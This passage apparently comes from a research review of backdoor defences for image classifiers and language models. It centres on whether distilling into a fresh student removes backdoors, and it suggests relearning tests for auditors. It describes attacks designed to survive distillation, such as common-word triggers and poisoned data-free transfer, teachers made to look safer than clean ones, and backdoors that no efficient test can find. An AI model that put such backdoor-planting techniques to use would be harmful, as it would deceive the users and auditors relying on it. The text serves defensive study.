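| FST | 0.8% → 100% | 0.8% → 99.9% | 0.6% → 85.5% | 0.4% → 90.4% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

A single triggered image among 1,000 brought the attack success rate of one of FST's backdoors back to 99.9%, while the same image raised the clean model's rate only to 8.1%. This is far stronger evidence than the reactivation results on CIFAR-10, because the clean models' rates barely rose.

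The defences sometimes work. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, the blended-noise backdoor's attack success rate stayed below 1% after ANP and relearning. The patch backdoor's rate returned to 87.1%, so an auditor who tested only the blended-noise backdoor would have missed ANP's failure.

Exact purification fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled images that contain the real trigger, which Min and colleagues add to 10% of the clean images. The purified model passes the test, but that may not mean the backdoor is gone. The fine-tuning trains the model to ignore the trigger, which may itself slow relearning. After relearning with the blended noise, the exactly purified model had a lower attack success rate (4.9%) than the never-poisoned one (8.1%). This is consistent with active resistance to relearning, though the difference is small.

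Path-Aware Minimization, Min and colleagues' own defence, comes close to this without knowing the true trigger. It reconstructs an approximate trigger from the suspect and trains the model to classify images with that trigger correctly. At each update, it computes the gradient at a point partway back towards the suspect's weights, where the backdoor is stronger, and uses that gradient to move the model further from the suspect. The results depended heavily on the size of this step back. With the blended noise, the attack success rate after relearning was 33.3% for a step of 0.1 and 2.7% for a step of 0.5. The researchers used different steps for different attacks, but suggest that a defender could choose one by watching clean accuracy.

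They explain these results by distance from the suspect. They mixed the two models' weights in varying proportions:

mixed weights = (1 − t) · suspect's weights + t · defended model's weights

With most defences, the backdoor worked on more than 20% of triggered images by the time the suspect's share was slightly over half. With exact purification, it stayed silent until the suspect's share passed 80%. So most defences stop changing the model as soon as the trigger no longer works, which leaves it close to one in which the backdoor works.

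By this reasoning a fresh student should do very well, since its weights were never near the suspect's. But the mixing experiment can't confirm this. Two networks that started from different random weights have their units in different orders, so averaging their weights usually gives a network that doesn't work at all. The trigger would usually fail in the mixed network even if the student still had the backdoor.

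### How much retraining is too much

Min and colleagues justify their test by saying that a clean model can't learn the backdoor from so few examples. That is true only for the numbers of examples they chose. Using ten patch images instead of five would have spoiled the test because, as they mention in an appendix, the clean model's attack success rate would have risen considerably.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, show how narrow the useful range can be. They studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, which people share to customise language models. Their main experiments used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and an adapter that made it output a malicious command after a trigger phrase. They repaired the adapter, merged it into the model, attached a new adapter and trained that on five poisoned examples:

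| Starting model | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs | Loss in the first epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired by removing one direction from the adapter's output | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Repaired on both the input and output sides | 48.7% | 100% | 100% | 1.72 |
| Base model without an adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Poisoned adapter set to zero | 0% | 100% | 100% | 2.27 |
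| Clean adapter, trained on 1,000 harmless examples | 0% | 41.7% | 100% | 3.02 |

After one epoch of training, the first repair has clearly failed. After two, it is indistinguishable from the base model, which never had a backdoor. An auditor who trained for two epochs and didn't test the base model for comparison would wrongly conclude that even deleting the poisoned adapter doesn't remove the backdoor.

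The speed of relearning seems to depend on how much of the backdoor is left. Fu and Gao removed more and more of the adapter's response to the trigger and repeated the test each time. With 58% of the response left, the attack success rate after one epoch was 100%. It fell to 75% with 28% left, 8% with 17% left, and zero with 12% left. Scrambling the directions in which the poisoned adapter changed the model slowed relearning, but adding random noise to the adapter didn't. Relearning speed therefore depends on the particular change the attacker made, not on the size of the adapter's weights.

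Most of these rates come from only 12 test prompts, so zero successes is compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. The loss in the first epoch is a finer measure. One of Fu and Gao's own repairs removes six directions at once. After one epoch, the model repaired this way had a rate of 0%, like the base model, but its loss was 1.98, compared with 2.27 for the base model. The repaired model may have kept a small head start that the attack success rate is too coarse to show.

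The last row of the table shows that the choice of clean model for comparison matters. After two epochs, the base model was at 100%, while the model with a clean adapter was at 41.7%, or 42.0% in a larger test with 50 prompts and three seeds. Ordinary training on harmless examples had made it harder to poison. A repaired model at 70% would therefore seem harder to poison than a clean model if compared with the base model, but easier if compared with the clean-adapter model. For a distilled student, the fair comparison is again with the never-poisoned twin's student, not with an untrained network or the twin itself.

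Some relearning tests leave out the clean model. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a test that re-poisoned models that answer questions about images, using 10 to 500 samples. Attack success rates were high again after as few as 50 samples in models treated with two older defences, but rose much more slowly in those treated with the paper's own method, OrthoPurify. The paper concludes that OrthoPurify forces the attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch. But the comparison includes only the undefended model and three defences, so it shows that OrthoPurify resists relearning better than the other defences, not that it does so as well as a model that never had a backdoor.

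Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of knowledge or skills from a model, have had the same argument. *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, by Feng, Xu and colleagues, points out that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, so the test itself may have taught the knowledge that seems to come back. *SHRED* (2026) handles this well by retraining each unlearned model on 40 of the examples it was supposed to forget, then comparing how much it improves with how much a model that had never seen any of them improves.

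### The nearest evidence on fresh students

None of these results come from a fresh student. The image defences randomise at most the final layer at the start. Fu and Gao's zeroed adapter is closer, because zeroing it deletes everything the attacker changed, and it relearns at the base model's speed. But this leaves a clean base model that is already trained, whereas a fresh student has to learn its abilities from the suspect model's answers, which could also pass on the backdoor.

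No published study appears to have run a relearning test for backdoors on a fresh student. The closest work, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025), studies unlearning. It trained small language models from scratch on equal parts English and Korean text, then tried to remove the Korean. It also trained an "oracle" on the English text alone, the equivalent of a never-poisoned twin. A parallel experiment removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

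In their first experiment, the oracle was the teacher. One student began with the weights of the model that had learned Korean, and the other with random weights. Both students learned to match the oracle's outputs almost perfectly on Korean text as well as English. The researchers then retrained the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and kept the best result at each point in the retraining.

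The student that inherited weights relearned Korean quickly, while the randomly initialized student relearned it at nearly the same speed as the oracle. The same pattern held for arithmetic and at every learning rate tested.

This is the clearest demonstration that a fresh start matters, because the teacher and the outputs were the same and only the starting weights differed. It also shows the limits of testing only outputs, since before retraining the two students answered almost identically, even on the material that one of them still partly retained. By analogy, two defended classifiers could have the same clean accuracy and attack success rate even though one of them would regain its old backdoor after retraining on a few examples.

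A real defender has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues next used imperfect teachers. They suppressed Korean in the model that knew it, using one of three standard unlearning methods, and distilled the result into a randomly initialized student. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than the suppressed models did without distillation, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained from scratch on filtered data.

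The teacher's quality made a difference. In the arithmetic experiment, the weakest student came from a teacher that still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. The better teacher solved 1.3% and 80%. Some of what the suppression missed may pass to the student, or a poor teacher may produce a student that relearns differently.

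### What happens between fresh and inherited

Lee and colleagues also tried students that were partly fresh. Before distillation, they changed every weight of the suppressed model:

new weight = (1 − α) · old weight + α · β · random noise

At α = 0 the student keeps all its weights, and at α = 1 and β = 1 it is completely fresh. Resistance to relearning is scored from 0, for the suppressed model, to 1, for a model trained from scratch on filtered data. In the language experiment the score rose roughly in line with α, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In arithmetic, α had to reach about 0.55 before it made a meaningful difference. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as the model trained on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation.

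This matters for defences such as that of Pang and colleagues, whose student keeps about 80% of the suspect model's weights unchanged. The two methods randomise weights differently, so their values of α aren't directly comparable. But the arithmetic results suggest that modest randomisation may not protect against relearning at all, even if it lowers the attack success rate. Somebody should run Min and colleagues' test on such a student.

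The evidence is thinner for a realistic model. Lee and colleagues tried to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters. Training a fresh student would have taken too much compute, so they used α = 0.25 and no noise, which only shrinks the weights. Their models resisted relearning better than the suppressed ones but lost almost five points on a general-knowledge test, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they trained too little, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as pretraining used.

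Three differences could limit how far these results carry over to backdoors, though the first two worry me less than the third. Korean is a broad skill that takes a lot of text to learn, while a backdoor is a single rule, so even a clean model could learn it quickly. That makes the test harder to calibrate but doesn't bias it toward either answer. The unlearning experiments were also run at small scale, as most backdoor experiments are.

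The important differences are in the teacher and the transfer set. Lee and colleagues' teachers had already stopped using Korean, and the transfer data included Korean text, so the students were trained on how such a model responds to Korean. A student distilled from the unrepaired suspect has no examples of the trigger being ignored to learn from. If it stays clean, that is because it had no backdoor behaviour to copy, which is not why Lee and colleagues' students lacked Korean. Their experiments are closer to a defence that first repairs the suspect and then distils it on data that includes the trigger, which few defenders can do.

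### Running the tests on a fresh student

An auditor can still run a proper relearning test on a fresh student, because it needs only the known trigger and a second student:

1. Use the never-poisoned twin's student as the control student.
2. Include a model that ought to fail, such as the suspect after light fine-tuning. If its backdoor doesn't return quickly, the test is too weak to find anything.
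3. Retrain the control student with increasing numbers of triggered examples until it begins to learn the backdoor. The useful doses are around and just below that point.
4. Retrain the suspect's student at the same doses, with several learning rates, and measure attack success after every epoch.
5. Repeat with other triggered examples and other seeds. When only one to ten examples carry the trigger, the choice of examples could easily affect the result.

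It is also worth repeating the test with a similar trigger that the attacker never used. A student may be easy to poison for dull reasons, such as too little training, and it will then learn any trigger quickly. The auditor can subtract this general weakness:

excess = (suspect's student with the real trigger − suspect's student with the unused trigger) − (control student with the real trigger − control student with the unused trigger)

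Suppose that after retraining, the suspect's student reaches an attack success rate of 40% with the real trigger and 12% with the unused one, while the control student reaches 15% and 11%. The gap between triggers is 28 points for the suspect's student and 4 for the control, an excess of 24 points. That would be good evidence that the student inherited something from the suspect, even if its attack success rate before retraining was zero. If the control student had also reached 40% with the real trigger, there would be no such evidence.

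The reactivation test needs the same pair of students. The auditor should search for altered triggers on each student separately, at several limits, and repeat the search on images without the trigger. If the search works equally well without the trigger, it has found an ordinary weakness of the model.

These tests would be most informative for the triggers most likely to survive distillation. If distillation on clean data always erases artificial patterns, as *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* states, a fresh student should relearn a yellow square no faster than its control. But it may need only a few examples to relearn a trigger made of common words or of patterns found in ordinary images, because it may have already learned the trigger's parts from the transfer set.

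## Teachers designed so that the student inherits the backdoor

Most evaluations use attacks designed for victims who run the poisoned model itself. An attacker who expects the victim to distil the model can choose a trigger that also affects the teacher's answers to clean inputs, so the student may learn the backdoor from data that looks harmless. A defence that removes every standard backdoor can still fail against this attacker.

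### Early attacks on image and text classifiers

In *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of attack for image classifiers. The attacker simulates the defender's distillation on a stand-in student before publishing the teacher. Averaged over several student architectures, the attack succeeded 95.92% of the time on handwritten digits, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on German traffic signs. When they varied the defender's distillation settings, the averages were 91.72% on digits and 92.37% on CIFAR-10.

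Wang and Zhao's objection applies here. A trigger like this may act as an adversarial pattern that also fools clean models, so it isn't clear how much of this success the students inherited.

*Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to text classifiers, such as models that sort reviews into positive and negative. Its attack succeeded on 60% to nearly 100% of triggered texts across five tasks and nine student models. With ordinary triggers, attack success on customer reviews fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students.

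The trigger reportedly works even when the teacher is clean. For customer reviews, the trigger was the pair of words "bonus" and "faster", which would probably push a classifier without a backdoor towards "positive" too. Attack success on this task ranged from about 50% to 90% and rose with the weight on the teacher's outputs. Students trained without a teacher had an attack success rate of at least about 50%, so only the increase above their rate can count as inheritance.

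In *INK*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023) used properties that ordinary images already have as triggers. Standard image backdoors mostly failed to reach the student, while theirs worked about as well in the student as in the teacher, and sometimes better. They explain that some clean images have enough of the property to set off the backdoor, so the teacher becomes a "poisoned labeler" that mislabels them, and the student learns from the wrong labels. A defender with a labelled transfer set might notice that the teacher assigns too many images to one class.

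### When the defender generates the transfer data

A defender who has no clean data can accidentally help the attacker. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained ten CIFAR-10 teachers, each with a different standard backdoor, and distilled them into smaller students. One set of students learned from 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, and another from images made by a generator that searches for inputs on which student and teacher disagree. The table gives attack success rates, and the last column adds the paper's proposed countermeasure. The averages are calculated from the paper's ten results.

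| Trigger | Teacher | Student, clean images | Student, generated images | Student, generated images with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* grid patch | 99.9% | 4.3% | 96.9% | 0.7% |
| Watermark | 100% | 11.1% | 93.9% | 22.5% |
| Trojan patch, 3 × 3 pixels | 98.7% | 1.7% | 96.8% | 33.3% |
| Blended picture | 99.7% | 4.3% | 74.4% | 23.1% |
| Trojan patch, 8 × 8 pixels | 99.6% | 9.3% | 57.2% | 17.8% |
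| *BadNets* square | 97.8% | 9.1% | 37.8% | 1.9% |
| Clean-label attack | 94.3% | 2.1% | 17.5% | 10.2% |
| Faint wave | 97.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Near-invisible pattern, first type | 100% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Near-invisible pattern, second type | 99.6% | 3.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Average attack success | 98.7% | 4.7% | 48.3% | 11.1% |
| Average clean accuracy | 92.8% | 75.8% | 78.3% | 72.0% |

The attacks are the same in both sets of students, so the difference comes from how the defender distilled. The students distilled on generated images are also slightly more accurate on average, so a defender who chose between the two methods by clean accuracy would pick the one that passes on the backdoors.

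Hong and colleagues tested two other methods that need no original data. Depending on the method, three to eight of the ten triggers transferred to the student with a success rate above 90%. The researchers suggest that triggers spread over the whole image are less likely to transfer, but the blended picture trigger also covers the whole image and still worked 74.4% of the time.

Hong and colleagues identify two routes by which a backdoor can pass from teacher to student. The first is a risk already seen with Yan and colleagues' generators: a search for disagreement can produce something like the trigger. The second is through the teacher's probabilities. One method uses patches cut from a single large photograph, which the teacher has no part in making, yet the grid patch and the watermark worked on its students 99.6% and 100% of the time. Hong and colleagues conclude that a backdoor can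 transfer without any triggers in the data. But this second route is less certain than the first, because they also suggest that random changes to the patches may produce noise resembling the watermark, in which case the teacher did see something like a trigger.

Results from one teacher may not apply to another. With a deeper teacher, the student's attack success rate for the grid patch was 4.6% instead of 96.9%. An evaluator who tested only the deeper teacher would have concluded that generated images were safe.

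The countermeasure, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD, has two parts. The first randomly shuffles the channels in the teacher's last few layers. An ordinary image relies on many channels, so shuffling usually ruins the teacher's prediction, whereas a triggered image relies on a few and often keeps its label. The method discourages the generator from making images whose labels survive, or gives such images less weight if they come from elsewhere. The second part acts late in training. It searches for one small pattern δ that changes the student's answers as much as possible and trains the student to ignore it:

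minimise over the student's weights, maximise over small δ: average of KL( student(x) ‖ student(x + δ) )

Either part can fail when used alone. In one comparison, shuffling alone reduced the grid patch's success rate to 0.3% but left the watermark's at 57.0%. The search for δ alone left the rates at 76.2% and 44.1%, respectively. Using both reduced them to 0.7% and 22.5%.

The countermeasure lowers clean accuracy by 6.3 points on average. Its students are less accurate and more often backdoored than students that learned from clean images, so it is worth using only if the defender can't get clean images. It also relies on the trigger using few channels, and an attacker who knows this might be able to design a trigger that uses more.

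### Existing backdoors in language models

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) brought the question to chat models in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. They began with six Llama 2 models that other researchers had backdoored to answer harmful requests when a trigger appears. They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, matching the teacher's probabilities on Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions. Then they sent each model 300 harmful requests, and another language model judged the answers. The false trigger rate is the share of harmful answers without the trigger:

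| Backdoor and its trigger | Teacher, false trigger rate | Teacher, attack success | Student, false trigger rate | Student, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one rare word | 2.7% | 23.3% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| MTBA, any one of several triggers | 5.0% | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| CTBA, several triggers at once | 5.3% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Sleeper, a phrase giving the year | 4.7% | 21.0% | 3.7% | 5.7% |
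| VPI, a topic | 3.3% | 19.3% | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| RLHF-p, a word at the end of the prompt | 12.7% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

No student's rate exceeded 6%. The largest gap between a student's two rates was 3 points (nine of 300 requests), for VPI. De Muri and colleagues explain that these triggers appear in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions, so the teacher's answers give the student almost nothing from which to learn the backdoor.

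This is weaker evidence than it looks, because five of the six backdoors hardly worked in the teacher. MTBA's trigger raised the teacher's rate of harmful answers by only 5 points, so there was little for a student to inherit. The BadNets trigger here is "BadMagic", the same rare word Mansurov and colleagues used to trigger refusals. Their teachers refused nearly every triggered prompt, which may be why their students inherited the backdoor and De Muri and colleagues' student didn't. RLHF-p is the most convincing failure to transfer, since its teacher responded to the trigger 93.3% of the time and its student 2.0%.

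### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues then tested triggers made of three words that are each common in the expected transfer set but rarely appear together. Each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probability of the target behaviour, but not enough to change its answers. The student matches those probabilities in thousands of contexts and so learns to connect the words with the behaviour.

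They checked this explanation by removing every Alpaca example that contained any of the three words and then putting the examples back in stages. The more examples they put back, the better the backdoor transferred, and most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the words.

For one trigger, though, 128 Alpaca prompts in the transfer set contained all three trigger words and could set off the teacher's backdoor. These prompts probably aren't the main reason the student inherits the backdoor, since examples with a single trigger word mattered more, but an evaluator should remove them and distil again to be sure.

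In the main experiments, the teacher was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and the student a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. One group of teachers had learned to answer harmful requests when the trigger appeared, and another to reply in French. The table shows what happened when the attacker expected the defender to use Alpaca:

| Actual transfer set | Harmful answers, clean teacher's student, no trigger | Harmful answers, backdoored teacher's student, no trigger | Same student, trigger | French answers, backdoored teacher's student, no trigger | Same student, trigger |
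|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, as expected | 10.0% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| ShareGPT, real conversations | 9.0% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 13.4% |
| Programming tasks | 9.0% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 1.9% | 50.2% |
| Maths problems | 20.0% | 15.8% | 24.0% | 0.2% | 10.6% |

The French results are easy to interpret because students of a clean teacher never answered in French. The backdoor worked 62.8% of the time when the attacker guessed the transfer set correctly and between 10.6% and 50.2% of the time when the guess was wrong. A wrong guess still helps the attacker because any two sets of English prompts share many common words, but the overlap can be small. For example, one word that appears 3,792 times in Alpaca appears only seven times in the maths problems.

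The harmful answers are harder to judge. With ShareGPT or programming tasks as the transfer set, the trigger raised the backdoored teacher's student's rate of harmful answers from about 2% to 8% or 9%. That is still slightly below the rate for a clean teacher's student without the trigger, which was about 10%. De Muri and colleagues don't report how often the clean teacher's students give harmful answers when the trigger is present, which is the baseline an evaluator would need.

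Without the trigger, the backdoored teacher's student looks safer than the clean teacher's student (1.9% against 10.0% with Alpaca), because the attacker also trained the backdoored teacher to refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger. A buyer who compared the two students on ordinary safety tests would choose the backdoored one.

An attacker can also plan for several transfer sets at once. When the attacker planned for Alpaca, ShareGPT or programming tasks, students distilled on ShareGPT gave harmful answers to 59.9% of triggered requests, up from 7.8%. The rate for students distilled on Alpaca fell from 23.9% to 16.9%, so planning for more sets can weaken the attack on any one of them. In the abstract of its 2026 conference version, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* claims only that the backdoor can "often" transfer when the attacker has partial information about the dataset.

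### How the student's training changes the result

Attack success varied widely with the student's learning rate, although De Muri and colleagues describe their attack as robust to the student's training settings. These results are for harmful answers, with Alpaca as both the expected and the actual transfer set.

| What the defender trains | Learning rate | No trigger | Trigger | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
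| All weights | 0.000005 | 31.6% | 39.9% | 61% |
| All weights | 0.00002 (default) | 2.0% | 23.9% | 60% |
| All weights | 0.00005 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 51% |
| All weights | 0.0001 | 18.0% | 78.9% | 38% |
| LoRA weights only | 0.00002 | 2.9% | 22.9% | 60% |
| LoRA weights only | 0.0002 | 3.7% | 48.2% | 58% |

When the defender trains all the weights, the highest rates come with a large loss of general knowledge, and few people would use those students. With LoRA, the higher learning rate doubled attack success and lowered the MMLU score by only two points. For the French backdoor, the same setting raised attack success to 80.5% with almost no loss. An evaluation that reports only one learning rate may therefore be far too optimistic about a defence that other people will run at a different rate.

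In Wang and Zhao's image experiments, a backdoor generally transferred better at higher temperatures and with more weight on the teacher's outputs. The choice of optimiser made almost no difference.

### Other pairs of models

De Muri and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more pairs of models, again using Alpaca:

| Teacher and student | Harmful answers, no trigger | Harmful answers, trigger | French, no trigger | French, trigger |
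|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 3B | 45.3% | 63.3% | 1.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 7B | 5.1% | 25.3% | 1.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B | 21.1% | 20.7% | 3.3% | 68.6% |

The Qwen student gave harmful answers to 63.3% of requests with the trigger, one of the highest rates in the paper, but also to 45.3% of requests without it. Distillation had mainly damaged the student's safety training, and the trigger raised the rate by 18 points. The trigger did not change the Mistral student's rate of harmful answers.

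The Mistral student acquired the French backdoor, at 68.6%, even though its teacher comes from a different developer. This is only one pair, but it shows that an unrelated base model doesn't reliably protect against a trigger made of common words. The Llama 2 student's French rates are identical to the Llama 3.2 student's in the main experiment, so one of the two pairs of figures may be a copying error.

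All of these students were pretrained chat models that could already handle French and write harmful answers, so these rates are weak evidence about students with random weights. The rates do apply to the language models that defenders are likely to use.

Smaller students may inherit less of the backdoor. In Mansurov and colleagues' test of such a trigger, students trained to match their teachers' probabilities refused 69.0% and 85.5% of triggered prompts when they were as large as their teachers, and 19.0% and 56.5% when they were smaller. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the larger students also started from their teachers' base models.

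Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, tested more directly whether the teacher's probabilities carry the backdoor. In their main method, the student writes a response and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. With the full trigger in 2% of prompts, attack success in one student reached 89.2%, compared with 53% to 62% for ordinary distillation. When they gave the student the average of the teacher's predictions for two prompts that differed only in the trigger, the student's responses to triggered and clean prompts became almost the same.

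Their defence uses this finding. It rewrites the unusual words in each prompt and, wherever this changes the teacher's probabilities too much, trains the student on the teacher's probabilities for the rewritten prompt instead. This lowered attack success from 89.2% to 15.0%. But the defence ignores common words when looking for possible triggers, so it would probably miss the triggers that De Muri and colleagues used.

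### What to add to an evaluation

An evaluation of distillation needs at least one attack designed to survive it. For images, the trigger could be a natural property of the pictures, as in *INK*, and for language models it could be a combination of common words. The evaluator should first check that the trigger has a low floor, meaning a low attack success rate on a model without the backdoor.

The evaluator should distil on at least two transfer sets, one that the attacker expected and one that the attacker couldn't have predicted. The second could be private data or data collected after the teacher's release. If attack success is 60% on the first and near the floor on the second, the report should say that the defence depends on keeping the transfer set secret. The evaluator should also count how often each part of the trigger appears in each set, because a second set that contains many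 of the trigger's words doesn't properly test what happens when the attacker guesses wrong.

The evaluator should measure attack success in the student even if the trigger does nothing in the teacher. *Taught Well Learned Ill* shows that a teacher can pass backdoor tests while students distilled from it on clean data have a backdoor. The teacher can also be clean and the transfer set poisoned, as in Ma and colleagues' experiments. With standard attacks, it makes sense to exclude from the average any setting where the trigger doesn't work on the teacher, but here that would remove the cases in which distillation creates a working backdoor.

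## When the trigger is unknown: what theory allows and what tests cannot reach

A researcher who tests a defence has usually planted the backdoor, so they know its trigger. Someone who downloads a model doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. They can't measure an attack success rate or a floor, or run the reactivation and relearning tests, which also start from a known trigger.

Some defences require knowing the trigger too. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, compare a language model's activations on prompts with and without the trigger, then edit the weights to suppress the difference. This reduced attack success to 0% on backdoors that make the model insert malicious code. They note that defences that don't require the trigger vary in effectiveness across models and attacks.

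### What a user can measure

A user can measure clean accuracy, overall and for each class, on their own labelled data. They can also look for triggered inputs as Yoshida and Fujino did, by comparing the suspect's answers with the student's. But a suspect with 92% accuracy and a student with 85% disagree on at least 7% of clean inputs. In 10,000 clean inputs, that is at least 700 disagreements, which would make a few triggered inputs hard to spot.

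The user can test the defence by planting their own backdoor in a copy of the suspect model, distilling the copy into a fresh student, and measuring attack success on the student with the trigger they chose. A rate near the floor shows that their transfer set and settings remove that kind of backdoor from that model. The attacker may have used another kind, so this test has the same weakness as a published benchmark.

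The chance that the student ends up with a working backdoor is a sum over the kinds of backdoor the suspect might have:

Σ (chance that the suspect has this kind) · (chance that this kind survives distillation)

Benchmarks help estimate only the second factor. In an invented example, 9% of suspects have a plain patch backdoor that survives 1% of the time, and 1% have a backdoor designed to survive, which survives 60% of the time. The total chance that a suspect has a backdoor that survives is 0.09 · 0.01 + 0.01 · 0.60 = 0.0069, or about 0.7%. The rarer kind accounts for 87% of that, so a benchmark limited to patches would miss most of the risk.

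### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests can't fully close this gap. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Anyone with the supplier's secret key can flip the classifier's answer on almost any input by changing the input slightly. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier from a supplier, who then sells applicants small changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

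They give two main types of construction:

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random features |
| What nobody can do efficiently without the key | Find an input on which the backdoored and original models differ | Tell the backdoored network from a clean one |
| What the tester may examine | The model's answers and its weights | The weights and the training data |
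| Assumption | One-way functions exist: some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding faint patterns in noisy data, are hard |

The signature backdoor adds a hidden check to the model, based on the digital signatures that prove who sent a message. Someone who inspects the network might notice the check and learn that there is a backdoor, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it. Even the existence of the random-feature backdoor is hidden. The supplier runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

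Both results rest on assumptions that cryptographers widely accept. Neither shows that every backdoor is undetectable. Someone who obtains a triggered input has a much better chance of detecting one. For the random-feature backdoor, one input and its triggered version are enough to reveal the key.

Fine-tuning may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that its answers stay the same but gradient descent doesn't change its weights. A student initialized with those weights would also have the backdoor.

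In May 2026, Eggen and colleagues extended the idea to two modern types of image classifier. They conjecture, but don't prove, that their backdoors are undetectable in practice. They didn't test distillation as a defence, and the high floors of some of their triggers would make such a test hard to interpret.

Attackers who can only poison training data are more limited. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers the hidden rule that determines which inputs are triggered. If an attacker can teach a model this rule through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by repeating the training. A rule that is too hard to learn can't enter the model this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a rule with a simple secret key became easier to reconstruct as the attack became more successful.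 With a much harder key, both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance.

This result is of little help to someone who has just downloaded a model. The defender in Kaneko's proof has labelled examples of triggered inputs, and having the weights doesn't supply them. In practice, defenders get these examples by deliberately trying to make the model misbehave or by investigating an attack that has already happened.

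### Why distillation can remove them anyway

A fresh student can lose a backdoor that nobody is able to find. Suppose the suspect gives exactly the same outputs as some clean model, except in a trigger region that a random transfer input hits with probability ε. If the defender draws N inputs independently, the chance that at least one falls in the region is:

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ Nε

If none does, the student receives exactly the training data that the clean model would have produced. With the same starting weights and random seed, it also ends up with exactly the same weights. Therefore, for any property a student might have:

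P(property, with the suspect as teacher) ≤ P(property, with the clean model as teacher) + Nε

With 50,000 inputs and an ε of one in a billion, Nε is 0.00005, or 0.005%. The bound applies to properties such as responding to the trigger, responding to an altered trigger, or relearning the backdoor unusually fast. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger is or whether there is one.

N counts every input that the teacher labels, including altered copies. A defender who makes a new random crop of each of 50,000 images in each of 200 epochs, and has the teacher label every crop, uses 10 million inputs. The table shows the chance that at least one input falls in the trigger region, treating the crops as independent draws:

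| ε | 50,000 inputs | 10 million inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.005% | 1% |
| One in a million | 4.9% | Over 99.9% |
| One in ten thousand | 99.3% | Almost 100% |

A single hit doesn't mean that the student has the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues' Qwen students barely learned the backdoor from 3,000 prompts, 60 of which contained the trigger. But once a hit is likely, the bound can no longer rule out a backdoor in the student.

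The user can't show by testing that ε is small enough. Checking 10,000 inputs without finding any misbehaviour gives an upper bound on ε of about 3/10,000, and multiplying that by 50,000 gives 15, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The case for a tiny ε comes from how the backdoor works. In a simplified version of the signature backdoor, the hidden check has n parts, and an input chosen without the key passes each with probability one half. With 30 parts, ε is 2⁻³⁰, or just under one in a billion. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using many more parts, such as 2,048.

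The closest published version of this argument is in Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. Their defender receives a function and one input, and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function. The chance of hitting a point that the attacker changed is at most one in five.
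2. Learn a new function from these labels and use it to predict the answer for the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote, so that the occasional contaminated sample doesn't matter.
4. Raise the alarm if the vote differs from the suspect's own answer.

They describe this as distillation plus ensembling. It works when ε is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible combination. The sample must be large enough to learn the task but small enough that it probably misses the trigger region. The Nε bound covers only the second requirement and would hold even for a student that had learned nothing, so the user still has to check clean accuracy.

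This also makes the negative result from Christiano and colleagues less alarming. They prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can protect every small circuit, but their proof uses a scrambled program whose answers look random. No student could learn such a function from examples, so distillation would produce a useless student without the backdoor, and its low clean accuracy would reveal the problem.

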